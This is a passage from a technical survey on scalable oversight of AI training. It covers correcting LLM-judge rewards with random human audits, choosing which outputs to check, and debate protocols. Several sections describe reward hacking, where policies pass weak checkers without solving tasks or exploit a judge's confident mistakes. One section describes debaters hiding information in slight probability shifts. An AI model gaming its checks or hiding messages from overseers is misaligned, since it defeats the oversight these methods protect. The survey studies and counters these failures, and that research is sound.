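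The team repeatedly revealed 100 expert labels at random and hid the rest. Combined with the judge's verdicts, those 100 labels gave as precise an estimate as 143 labels alone, close to the 140 that the formula predicts. Methods that spread the expert labels unevenly raised the 143 to 148–157. The judge's verdicts alone gave much narrower confidence intervals, but these were centred on the wrong value and contained the true rate far less often than they should have.

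Martinon and colleagues also ran a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, in which 500 human labels and 1,000 additional judge scores were worth about 1,100 human labels. That is a gain of 2.2, well below the limit of about 5, because there were too few additional judge scores. A third of all outputs had human labels, and for that share the formula gives almost exactly 2.2. Getting close to the limit with a good judge requires many more unlabelled outputs.

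A judge's usefulness for comparing two systems depends on how well it predicts the difference between them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that with plenty of unlabelled text, the share of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels.

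In tests of the method on six machine-translation datasets, MetricX, a learned metric, narrowed the confidence intervals substantially more than BLEU, an older metric that counts matching word sequences. Correcting with human labels also made a badly biased language-model judge, GEMBA, usable. Intervals based only on GEMBA's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

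When there were few human labels in simulations by Gao and colleagues, the usual significance test with corrected scores could produce false positives too often, partly because the estimated tuning weight was unstable. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random sign changes would produce, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences. Scoring both systems on the same texts helped in nearly all cases, which is consistent with the argument for common random numbers.

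Human checks should also continue after the judge has proved accurate. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards where the platform chooses which pairs of models to show people. Their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments without losing precision, because the judge's predictions let the platform show expensive comparisons less often. But they also prove that if the chance of sampling a comparison falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can converge at the usual speed. This result applies whenever human preferences are noisy, even with a good judge.

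### When experts can only rule answers out

The methods so far use a full human label for each checked output, but no single expert may be able to provide one when a question spans several specialties. For instance, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such partial judgments.

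Suppose a question has K possible answers, each in a different expert's field. The developer picks an expert at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that expert's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, which gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one wrong answer, which is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

A correct model answer never matches the option that the expert ruled out. A wrong one matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of the model's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, then 1 − q = (1 − accuracy)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

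accuracy = (K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

With four options, this amounts to scoring an answer 1 if it differs from the ruled-out option and −2 if it matches. A correct answer always scores 1, while a wrong one scores 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 one-third of the time, averaging 0. The score is therefore an unbiased signal of each answer's correctness and could in principle serve as a policy-gradient reward.

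The random choice of expert is essential. If experts could choose what to rule out, they would probably pick obviously wrong options, which the model rarely gives. The model would then give the ruled-out option too rarely, so the formula would overestimate the model's accuracy.

A "no" also carries less information than an ordinary label. If a question has K options, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy "no" labels to match the variance of one ordinary label, where accuracy is the model's accuracy. That is 3.5 for a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, but 71 for a model with 20% accuracy on 16-option questions.

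Since the random questions produce both kinds of label, the developer can combine the two accuracy estimates. Inverse-variance weighting, which weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance, minimises the variance of the combination. With four options, 80% accuracy, and three "no" labels for every ordinary one, the ordinary estimate gets a weight of about 0.54, and the combined variance is 46% lower than with the ordinary labels alone. The combination is unbiased if the weights come from separate data. Weights estimated from the same data can introduce a bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

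Adding 900 "no" labels to 300 ordinary ones reduced the standard deviation of the accuracy estimate from about 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points on four-option medical exam questions. On a 16-way classification of Japanese financial reports, where the model was right only about a fifth of the time, the reduction was smaller, from 2.9 to 2.6 points. Yin and colleagues generated all these labels from answer keys, so the experiments don't show how often real experts would wrongly rule out the correct answer.

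They also used the estimates to guide two systems that automatically search for better workflows of prompts and model calls, without changing the model's parameters. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each system, the team tried both q and the corrected accuracy as the search signal and reported the better result. The correction is a linear function of q, so on the same labels both signals rank workflows identically. Any difference in their results probably came from chance in the search or from how the searching model responded to the numbers.

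### Training a policy with corrected signals

Most of this evidence concerns measuring a fixed model. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the correction in training, applying it to gradients instead of rewards. The method takes the judge's gradient on unlabelled examples and adds the difference between the trusted gradient and the judge's gradient on labelled ones. A tuning weight, updated during training, again controls how much the judge contributes. For a simple policy gradient, correcting the gradients has much the same effect as correcting the rewards, because the gradient is linear in the reward.

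GRPO normalises rewards by their group's standard deviation, so it matters whether trusted rewards and a judge's scores are combined before or after this step. Frankel and colleagues choose some prompts at random and assign both a trusted reward and a judge's score to every output for those prompts. They compute one set of advantages from the trusted rewards and another from the judge's scores, then combine the resulting gradients. The average update is the same as if GRPO had used trusted rewards for every prompt. Mixing the rewards before normalising them would lose this guarantee. This method requires the developer to label whole groups, so the same number of labels covers fewer prompts.

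Llama-3.2-3B was trained with GRPO on school mathematics, using trusted rewards for 5%, 10% or 30% of prompts and a noisier reward model for the rest. The unbiased correction led to higher accuracy than either training on trusted rewards alone or pooling both kinds of reward without a correction. Its accuracy was 1.5 to 2 points lower than that of a version that accepts some bias to reduce variance further. That version reached 72.1% with trusted rewards for 5% of prompts and 75.2% with trusted rewards for 30%.

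A second experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on stored pairs of responses without generating new ones. The table shows how often the trained policy favoured the preferred response in held-out pairs.

| Share of pairs with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled without correction | Unbiased correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
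| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

With trusted labels for 5% of the pairs, the corrected method did slightly better than a run trained only on trusted labels, with six times as many of them. That reduction in labels is larger than we would expect from the variance formula for a judge with 90% agreement. One possible reason is that the corrected method trained on the whole dataset, while the comparison run used only the labelled pairs.

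This experiment is a weak test of bias removal because the team simulated the judge by randomly flipping 10% of the preference labels, which mostly weakens the training signal. A related experiment on training reward models used real judges that systematically preferred certain styles. Trusted labels covered 5% of the data, and the last three columns give accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled without correction | Unbiased correction |
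|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% |
| Untrained reward model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% |

With the best judge, pooling did almost as well as the corrected method, but with the two worst judges it was harmful. The corrected method never did worse than trusted labels alone. With the untrained judge, its results were exactly the same as with trusted labels alone, which would be expected if the tuning weight had fallen to about zero.

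Neither policy-training experiment had people check the policy's own outputs. In the GRPO runs, the trusted reward came from verifying the final answer to a mathematics problem. In the preference experiment, it came from UltraFeedback, whose original labels came from GPT-4. The results suggest that corrected signals can train a better policy than scarce trusted labels alone, but they do not show how many human labels these signals would save during reinforcement learning.

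## Choosing which outputs to check

If people check every output with the same probability, they spend most of their time on outputs that the judge already scores correctly. A developer can instead check some outputs more often than others. The reward stays unbiased as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of a check and the developer divides each correction by that chance. If q is the chance for a particular output, the spot-check reward becomes

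R = S + (C/q) · (Y − S)

As before, S is the judge's score, Y is the human label, and C is 1 if a human checks the output and 0 otherwise. C/q still averages 1 for every output. The developer can base q on the prompt, the output, the judge's score or earlier checks, but has to fix q before seeing the label.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends audits of this kind as the default whenever evaluators have a budget for human labels. It also lets them use an audit's labels to improve the judge's predictions in the same audit. They split the outputs into parts and fit the predictor for each part on labels from the other parts, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

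### The best checking probabilities

Let e be the typical size of the judge's error on one kind of output, measured as the square root of the mean squared difference between S and Y. The variance of the reward is then

Var(R) = Var(Y) + E( e²/q ) − E( e² )

Only the middle term depends on the checking probabilities. Raising q slightly for one kind of output reduces e²/q at a rate of e²/q², and each unit of probability costs c, the price of a check. If some kind of output offered a larger reduction for the same money, the developer could lower the variance by moving checks there. At the best allocation, e²/(q²c) is therefore the same for every kind of output, which gives

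best q = constant × e / √c

The budget determines the constant in this rule, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. If the rule gives some outputs a probability above 1, the developer should check all of those outputs and divide the remaining budget among the rest by the same rule.

For example, suppose people can check 5% of outputs and every check takes the same effort. The judge's mean squared error is 0.01 on the 90% of outputs that are "safe" and 0.25 on the 10% that are "risky". The root mean squared errors are 0.1 and 0.5, so it is best to check risky outputs five times as often as safe ones.

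| Checking rule | Safe outputs checked | Risky outputs checked | Average of e²/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 5% | 0.68 |
| In proportion to mean squared error | 1.5% | 36.8% | 0.68 |
| In proportion to typical error (best) | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0.39 |

Uniform checking would need to cover 8.7% of outputs to match the best rule. Checking in proportion to the mean squared error targets the riskier outputs too heavily and always gives the same variance as uniform checking. If a risky output took four times as much work to check as a safe one, the best ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5.

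To estimate the policy gradient precisely, the developer should multiply e by the length of the direction term ∇ log π, because errors matter more on outputs that move the parameters further.

The size of the budget is also a choice. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best uniform rate for estimating an average:

best rate = √[ (cheap cost / check cost) × E(e²) / (Var(Y) − E(e²)) ]

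In the example, the judge's mean squared error, E(e²), is 0.034. If human labels split evenly, a human check costs 100 times as much as generating an output, and an output with one verdict from the judge costs 1.2 times as much as the output alone, the best rate is to check about 4% of outputs. When the judge's mean squared error is nearly as large as the variance of the human labels, the judge doesn't help and people should label every output.

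### When the safe group is not safe

Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of safe outputs, which gives the mean squared error of 0.01 in the example, but the developer believes it is almost never wrong on them and lowers their checking probability to 0.1%. That frees enough checks to cover 49% of the risky group. However, the average of e²/q rises to 9.05, about 13 times its value under uniform checking.

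The reward is still unbiased, but most of the correction now comes from very rare checks. A wrong answer in the safe group that the judge accepts earns a reward of 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −999 in the remaining case. A batch of 10,000 outputs contains about 90 mistakes in the safe group, and there is only a 9% chance that anyone checks any of them. Most updates therefore reinforce the judge's mistakes, and an occasional update gets a very large correction.

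The simplest remedy is to set a minimum probability of checking each output. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) does this by mixing the targeted rule with uniform checking. An equal mixture would check 2.6% of the safe group and 27% of the risky group, which lowers the average of e²/q from 9.05 to 0.45. If the developer had already been using the best rule, the same mixture would have raised the average only from 0.39 to 0.43. Mixing adds no bias, provided the developer divides by the mixed probability. An equal mixture's average is also at most double that of uniform checking, however wrong the error estimates are.

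Stratification fixes the number of checks in each group. From 1,000 outputs, the developer might draw exactly 32 of the 900 safe ones and 18 of the 100 risky ones. With independent draws, the number of checks in the risky group would typically range from about 10 to 26. Each output's chance of being checked is still known, so stratification adds no bias either. If the judge makes the same error on every output in a group, that error also adds no noise to the estimated average, because the number of checks is fixed and each one finds the same gap. A policy gradient benefits less, because the checked outputs change the parameters in different directions.

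Clipping limits the weight 1/q but adds bias. With a limit of 50 and a checking probability q of 0.1%, the average correction is only 5% of what it should be. A wrong answer that the judge always accepts would then earn 0.95 on average instead of 0, so training would encourage it nearly as much as if nobody checked. Raising the minimum checking probability to 2% also keeps the weights at or below 50, without adding bias, but requires checking another 1.7% of all outputs.

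Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47, however large the penalty. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group with four failures and four "hacks", meaning outputs that pass a weak check without solving the task. If an audit catches one hack and the corrected reward is −5.94, that hack gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each. Averaged over which hacks the audits catch, the push on the hacks is close to zero, although a full audit would push strongly against them.

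### Estimating where the judge is wrong

The best rule for choosing outputs requires knowing how large the judge's error is on each one before a human checks it. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) estimates this error from the predictive model's own uncertainty. But models are often overconfident, and a judge fooled by an exploit may give the same confident verdict every time. Past differences between human labels and judge scores are probably a better guide, at least for outputs similar to those already checked.

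Poor guesses can make targeting worse than checking at random. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model deliberately trained on few examples. Targeted sampling gave a less precise estimate than uniform sampling. Their method estimates how far to move from the targeted rule towards the uniform one, and can also guard against the worst case within a set margin of error. It beat both rules in this test. They prove that it is never worse than either, given enough data and consistent error estimates.

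*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) introduces OPAL, a method that makes the probability of checking an output a smooth function of its uncertainty score. It chooses the function that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. Because the function is smooth, a single bad score is less likely to produce an extreme probability.

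Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays, comparing the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40. With labels for 10% to 20% of the images, OPAL's estimate was about as precise as one made without a model from nearly three times as many labels. OPAL also beat uniform and uncertainty-proportional checking at every budget. Part of the nearly threefold gain comes from the model's predictions, which uniform checking also uses, so the gain from choosing the images well is smaller.

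### Targeted checks during training

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested audits during reinforcement learning in two coding environments. A weak check gave the rewards, and a stronger check could identify hacks among the outputs that passed. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from models whose outputs were about a quarter hacks.

An experiment in the first environment, which uses problems from the programming site LeetCode, shows what happens without dividing by the checking probability. A random third of passing outputs was audited. A hack received a reward of 3.5 if it escaped and −2.5 if it was caught, for an average of about 1.5. An honest failure received 0.5, so hacking still had the higher average reward. At the end of training, 46% to 56% of outputs were hacks, about as many as with no audits.

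Their own method audits whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passing outputs, because a hack gains the largest advantage there. It stops after checking a fixed share of the passing outputs. The method is biased, since groups with many passes often have no chance of an audit. But it nearly eliminated hacking on LeetCode with about half as many checks as random audits.

In the second environment, Countdown-Code, they compared it with two unbiased corrections that used the same penalty and a similar number of checks. One corrects the reward of each audited output, and the other corrects the advantages of a whole group after normalisation, much as Frankel and colleagues do.

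| Method | Expected share of passing outputs checked | Held-out accuracy, compared with the biased method |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 100% | Between 2.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher |
| Unbiased, output by output | 28% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Unbiased, by group, equal probabilities | 28% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Unbiased, by group, more checks where few outputs pass | 28% | 1.2 points lower (one run) |

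The unbiased methods reduced hacking to about 2% or less. For a given batch, their average update is the same as that of a full audit, so their lower accuracy must come from the noise in the corrections and from which groups the audits reached. The last row supports unequal checking with a minimum probability (10% in that run). However, choosing the probabilities required checking 5,250 outputs in advance, compared with a training budget of about 1,500 checks.

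Bias did more harm when checks were scarce. With a checking budget of 10% on LeetCode, the biased method left hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while the unbiased group correction reduced it to 0.8% in its single run. The experiments used small models and an automatic strong check that Li, Wang and colleagues assume is reliable. Errors in human labels would add noise, and dividing by a small probability would amplify that noise.

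Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that without audits, it is impossible to tell which accepted answers are wrong, even from a complete record of the weak checker's verdicts. In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker tested only the last two. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of the model's outputs passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. Their method uses audits to find a direction that makes hacks less likely, then removes the part that would change the acceptance rate. With this method, 97.2% of outputs were correct when the audits covered every accepted output, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter.

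The task was artificial, and the method may be hard to transfer. Li, Wang and colleagues had to adapt it for Countdown-Code because the original version collapsed the policy within one step.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also use a weaker judge for most outputs and send only those it is uncertain about to a stronger judge, without dividing by any probability. This avoids extreme rewards but generally gives a biased estimate of the stronger judge's score, because the stronger judge never corrects the weaker judge's confident mistakes. The policy can also learn to produce outputs that lead to such mistakes. To remove the bias, the developer could also send a small random share of the confident cases to the stronger judge and weight those corrections by the inverse of the sampling probability.

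Xu, Lu and colleagues tested the version without weights in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained a reward model to compare two responses and estimate how unfamiliar each pair was relative to its training data. They sent pairs whose unfamiliarity exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They did not send pairs just because they were close calls, since a stronger judge may not be able to settle a genuine tie.

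They compared this rule with sending about the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RewardBench and RM-Bench test how accurately a judge picks the better response. The other two benchmarks measure how often the trained policy's answers win.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | None sent | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
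| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Arena-Hard | about 18% | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.8 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | about 18% | 25.4 | 26.0 | 26.5 | – |

DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs, so counting calls somewhat overstates the advantage of choosing pairs by uncertainty. But this method was still more accurate than random choice for a given amount of time. On RewardBench, sending 24% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5%, chosen at random, took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

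The evidence from policy training is weaker. The gains are only a point or two. Sending 6% of pairs at random gave a lower Arena-Hard score than sending none (26.5 against 28.1), which suggests that chance differences are about as large as the gains. Xu and colleagues did not compare their method with a reweighted version, so it is unclear how much the bias mattered.

### How many checks are enough

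In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) varied the audit rate in a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which an agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives feedback. Of the ten evaluators, two were honest, three told the truth in half of the situations and inverted the reward in the other half, and five praised every action. The agent used random audits to learn when to trust each evaluator.

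When fewer than about 1% of rounds were audited, the agent failed to learn whom to trust. Performance rose steeply between 1% and 5%, then levelled off. But the environment was synthetic, with a fixed mix of evaluators and a simple boundary between trustworthy and untrustworthy situations, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold in language model training.

Their theory suggests why the threshold should vary. The number of rounds needed to discover that evaluators are wrong about some kind of situation is proportional to 1/(audit rate × the situation's frequency). Auditing 5% of rounds yields one useful audit per 2,000 rounds if the evaluators mislead the agent in 1% of situations, but only one per 200,000 if they mislead it in 0.01%.

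### Rare outputs with high stakes

The best checking rule already selects high-stakes outputs more often, because a mistake about a reward of 1,000 is much larger than one about a reward of 1. But it can only be applied to outputs the policy has produced. If one output in 100,000 is catastrophic, a training run of a million outputs will contain about ten catastrophic ones, and checking 5% of outputs at random has a 61% chance of missing them all. A monitor that flags suspicious outputs for certain review could catch most of the ten, though its false alarms would also have to be reviewed. Even then, ten examples may be too few for the policy to learn what they have in common.

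A run of 50,000 outputs would have a 61% chance of containing no catastrophic output. The estimator would still be unbiased over many runs, but in a run without catastrophic outputs there would be none to reweight. Christiano's proposal to oversample high-stakes decisions helps if the developer knows which prompts lead to such decisions and how often those prompts arise in use.

Otherwise, the developer has to create examples, for instance by having people or other models search for prompts that make the policy fail. Human labels on these examples can teach the policy to avoid such failures. But nobody knows how often the examples would have occurred naturally, so they cannot be weighted correctly to give an unbiased estimate of the policy's average performance.

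## Sampling inside debates and recursive evaluations

Spot checks work only if someone can judge a whole output, and a long research report or a large code change may be too big for that. A recursive evaluation splits the task into parts and keeps splitting them until a judge can score each piece directly. A fixed rule then combines the scores, level by level, into a score for the whole output. With five parts at each of three levels, there are 125 of these smallest pieces, or leaves, and each further level multiplies the number by five. The developer therefore has to sample inside the evaluation too, and how well this works depends mostly on the combining rule.

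### Following one random path

Suppose a report's score is the average of its five chapters' scores, each chapter's score is the average of its five sections' scores, and each section's is the average of its five paragraphs'. The developer can pick a chapter at random, then one of its sections, then one of that section's paragraphs, and have the judge score only that paragraph. Every paragraph has a 1 in 125 chance of being picked, so the expected score is the average over all 125, which is the report's score. If some parts count for more than others, the developer picks each part with a probability equal to its weight.

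This estimate is unbiased and requires one judgment instead of 125. If each verdict is 0 or 1, its variance is at most 0.25 at any tree depth. Differences between paragraphs add noise to the estimate, just as noisy verdicts do, and the developer can reduce this noise by averaging over several paths.

Random paths do badly if a single flaw anywhere is fatal, as in a proof or a security review. If one of 125 leaves is flawed, a random path finds the flaw with probability 1/125. To estimate the number of flaws without bias, the developer has to count each discovery as 125 and each miss as 0, so the estimate from one path has a mean of 1 and a variance of 124. A 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 373 random paths, about three times the work of judging every leaf once. Even if the developer never samples the same leaf twice, it takes 119 paths.

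### Letting an opponent choose the path

In a debate, an opponent chooses the path. If the opponent knows where the flaw is, three choices and one judgment expose it every time. The judge then sees the worst leaf rather than a typical one. This is useful for finding fatal flaws but not for estimating average quality, because a report with one poor paragraph would score as badly as a report with 125 poor paragraphs.

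*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three assumptions behind debate: both models have an incentive to debate properly, they have the same abilities, and one of them is truthful. Equal abilities may not be enough, since finding a flaw can be much harder than creating one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of these claims is false. But the opponent can't find out which one without factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. The opponent has to guess at every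 level, so with five intervals and three levels the chance of success is back to about 1 in 125.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, ran into it in experiments with human debaters.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

Guessing works better when the conclusion does not depend on every part. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use the example of a claim that counts as true if most published studies support it. Suppose a debater says two thirds of the studies support it. If the claim is actually false, at least a sixth of all the studies must be misreported, which is a quarter of those listed as supporting. An opponent who picks one of the listed studies at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misreported one, no matter how many studies there are.

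The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. If the opponent samples parts with the best possible probabilities, it finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ, wherever the errors are. The opponent can compute those probabilities by solving a linear program, using only the combining rule and the debater's claimed answers. Over d levels, the opponent catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

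| Rule at every level | ρ | Leaves at three levels | Chance of catching a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts must hold | 5 | 125 | 1 in 125 |
| Majority of five, four claimed true | 2 | 125 | At least 1 in 8 |
| Majority of 99, 66 claimed true | just under 4 | 970,299 | At least 1 in 64 |
| Majority of 99, 50 claimed true | 50 | 970,299 | 1 in 125,000 |

The protocol sets a limit on ρ in advance, and a debater whose argument exceeds it loses at once. An honest debater whose argument would exceed the limit has to find a less sensitive one, which may not exist for every true claim. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ judgments if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, all the leaf questions differ, and the protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking. The method therefore does not reduce the number of judgments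 needed for a proof in which every step matters, because ρᵈ then equals the number of leaves.

Chen and colleagues show that the opponent may be unnecessary when results tolerate errors. If a result stays the same whenever fewer than 1% of the judgments behind it change, then a false result requires at least 1% of the reported judgments to be wrong. A random check finds a wrong judgment at least 1% of the time, so 299 checks find one with at least 95% probability, even if the evaluation contains millions of judgments. The model must also prove that it combined the judgments as agreed. This proof uses techniques from cryptography and complexity theory that require a formal description of the whole computation. To make a fragile task more robust, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

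### How noise becomes bias on the way up

Unbiased scores at the leaves give an unbiased score at the top if they are averaged, but taking their minimum can bias the top score downward. Suppose two parts are equally good and a judge scores each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The lower score is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below the true value. With five equally good parts the gap is 1.16σ, and with 125 it is about 2.6σ.

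A developer who scores an essay by its worst paragraph would therefore penalise long essays even when every paragraph is equally good. The policy could then raise its reward by writing fewer paragraphs.

Repeated verdicts reduce this bias slowly. Averaging four verdicts per part halves both the noise and the bias, whereas for a smooth function the bias would fall to about a quarter. The bias matters mostly when the parts are of similar quality. If one of two parts is worse by 2σ, the minimum is only 0.05σ too low on average.

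Scoring the apparently worst part again is also only a partial fix. It removes the bias when the parts are equally good. But if one part is worse by 2σ, the judge picks the wrong part about 8% of the time, so the new score is on average 0.16σ too high.

The same thing happens with 0-or-1 verdicts. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound leaves and all 125 leaves have to pass, a flawless output passes only 28% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts on each leaf raises this to 96%, but requires three times as many verdicts.

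### Stopping at a random depth

Judges can often give a rough score without completing the full recursion, for instance by skimming a chapter. Always stopping at the same depth saves work but leaves any bias in the rough score. Random truncation removes that bias by occasionally going deeper and giving those cases more weight.

Let Y₀ be the score from a quick look at the whole output, Y₁ the score after one level of splitting, and so on. The full evaluation equals Y₀ plus all the corrections Y₁ − Y₀, Y₂ − Y₁ and so on. The developer draws a random stopping depth N and computes

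estimate = Y₀ + Σ (Yᵢ − Yᵢ₋₁) / P(N ≥ i), summed over i = 1, …, N

As with spot checks, dividing each correction by its chance of being included keeps the estimate unbiased. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) gives a short proof for this method, which is usually called Russian roulette. *Unbiased Monte Carlo* (2014) credits the general theory to Chang-Han Rhee and Peter Glynn, and also cites Don McLeish's work.

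For an evaluation with no fixed maximum depth, both the variance and the expected amount of work can be infinite. Suppose each further level multiplies the squared error of the score by a and takes b times as much work as the level before, and the evaluation continues to the next level with probability c. The variance is finite only if c is greater than a, because otherwise the weights grow at least as fast as the squared corrections shrink. The expected work is finite only if c is less than 1/b. Both conditions can hold only if a × b is less than 1, which means the squared error must fall faster than the work grows.

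If every part splits into five and the judge scores all of them, b is 5 and c has to be below 0.2. If each level halves the typical error, a is 1/4, so c would also have to be above 0.25, and no value meets both conditions. If each level cuts the typical error to a third, a is 1/9, so any c between 0.11 and 0.2 works. Real evaluations have limited depth, so the variance and the amount of work are always finite, but when these conditions fail, at least one of them grows quickly with depth.

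Random truncation makes the search for a fatal flaw even harder, because a flaw visible only in a leaf doesn't produce small corrections earlier in the path. If a random path continues with probability 1/2 at each of the three levels, the variance of the flaw estimate rises from 124 to 999.

Even where the method works, it may not be worth using. *Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Expected Cumulative Cost* (2018) shows that if variance matters at all, a fixed stopping depth is better when the budget is small enough. With a random depth, staying within such a budget on average requires very small chances of going deep, which produce very large weights.

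### Debate with a noisy judge

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol for judges whose answers to the same question may vary. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan for the review includes many human judgments, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Debater A claims that carrying out the plan would give the answer "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and debater B disputes this. The theory covers only questions where the true probability of a "yes" is above two thirds or below one third.

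Small errors in A's stated probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the protocol needs a limit on how much they can change the final answer. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of all the judgments by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ. When the answer is the verdict on one random leaf, K is about 1. When all 125 leaves have to pass, K can be as high as 125. For example, lowering every leaf's chance of passing from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all of them pass by about 12 percentage points.

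The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. The protocol sets the required precision through d = 150K, rounded up.
2. A works through the computation one bit at a time. Before each bit, A states the probability that it will be 1, for instance a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
3. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If at least one debater chose at random, the result is random, so neither can control it.
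4. The bit is 1 if this result is no greater than A's stated probability, and 0 otherwise.
5. B makes its own estimate of the probability and can stop the debate. An honest B does so if the two estimates differ by at least 1/(2d).
6. If B stops the debate, the judge answers the disputed question 192 · d² · log 100 times. B wins if the average differs from A's probability by at least 1/(4d), and otherwise A wins.
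7. If B never stops the debate, the last bit decides the winner.

With K = 1, d is 150, so the judge has to detect errors of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The proof uses the natural logarithm, so one disputed step requires 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, judgments. This number grows with the square of K, reaching about 311 billion for K = 125. It does not depend on the length of the computation, so the saving appears only in extremely long computations.

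The constants are looser than they need to be. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives about 3.3 million judgments for the same precision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend the constants in a computer-checked proof of the protocol's correctness over those in the paper. Even with a tighter bound, the argument needs about 1.9 million judgments when the true probability is near one half, because it requires the judge's average to be within 1/1,200 of that probability 98% of the time.

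The protocol guarantees that the debater defending the correct answer wins at least 60% of the time. If correct answers lost 40% of the time and incorrect answers won 40% of the time, using the outcome as a reward would shrink the expected update to a fifth of the size it would have if outcomes were always right. The majority outcome of about 65 independent debates would be right 95% of the time.

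Training may not require settling each dispute so precisely. A developer could instead penalise A by the squared difference between its stated probability and a single new verdict. On average, that penalty is lowest when A states the true probability, so one verdict gives an unbiased incentive. But an error of 1/600 would raise the average penalty by less than three millionths, so debaters are unlikely to learn to be that precise. The protocol's guarantee would not apply to this scheme.

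Any tolerance for error also gives debaters some freedom. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can shift its stated probabilities slightly, still win, and use the shifts to convey information about something other than the question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though no single shift is large enough to affect the outcome.

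### How much of a debate the judge has to read

The more recent *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number of bits a judge has to read in a debate grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. This seems hard to reconcile with twenty million judgments.

The method represents the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the gate and three more to check its output against its two inputs. If there is a mistake and the opponent points to it, the judge can settle the debate with these 23 bits. No method can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input, and letting the judge choose at random which bits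 to read saves at most about three bits.

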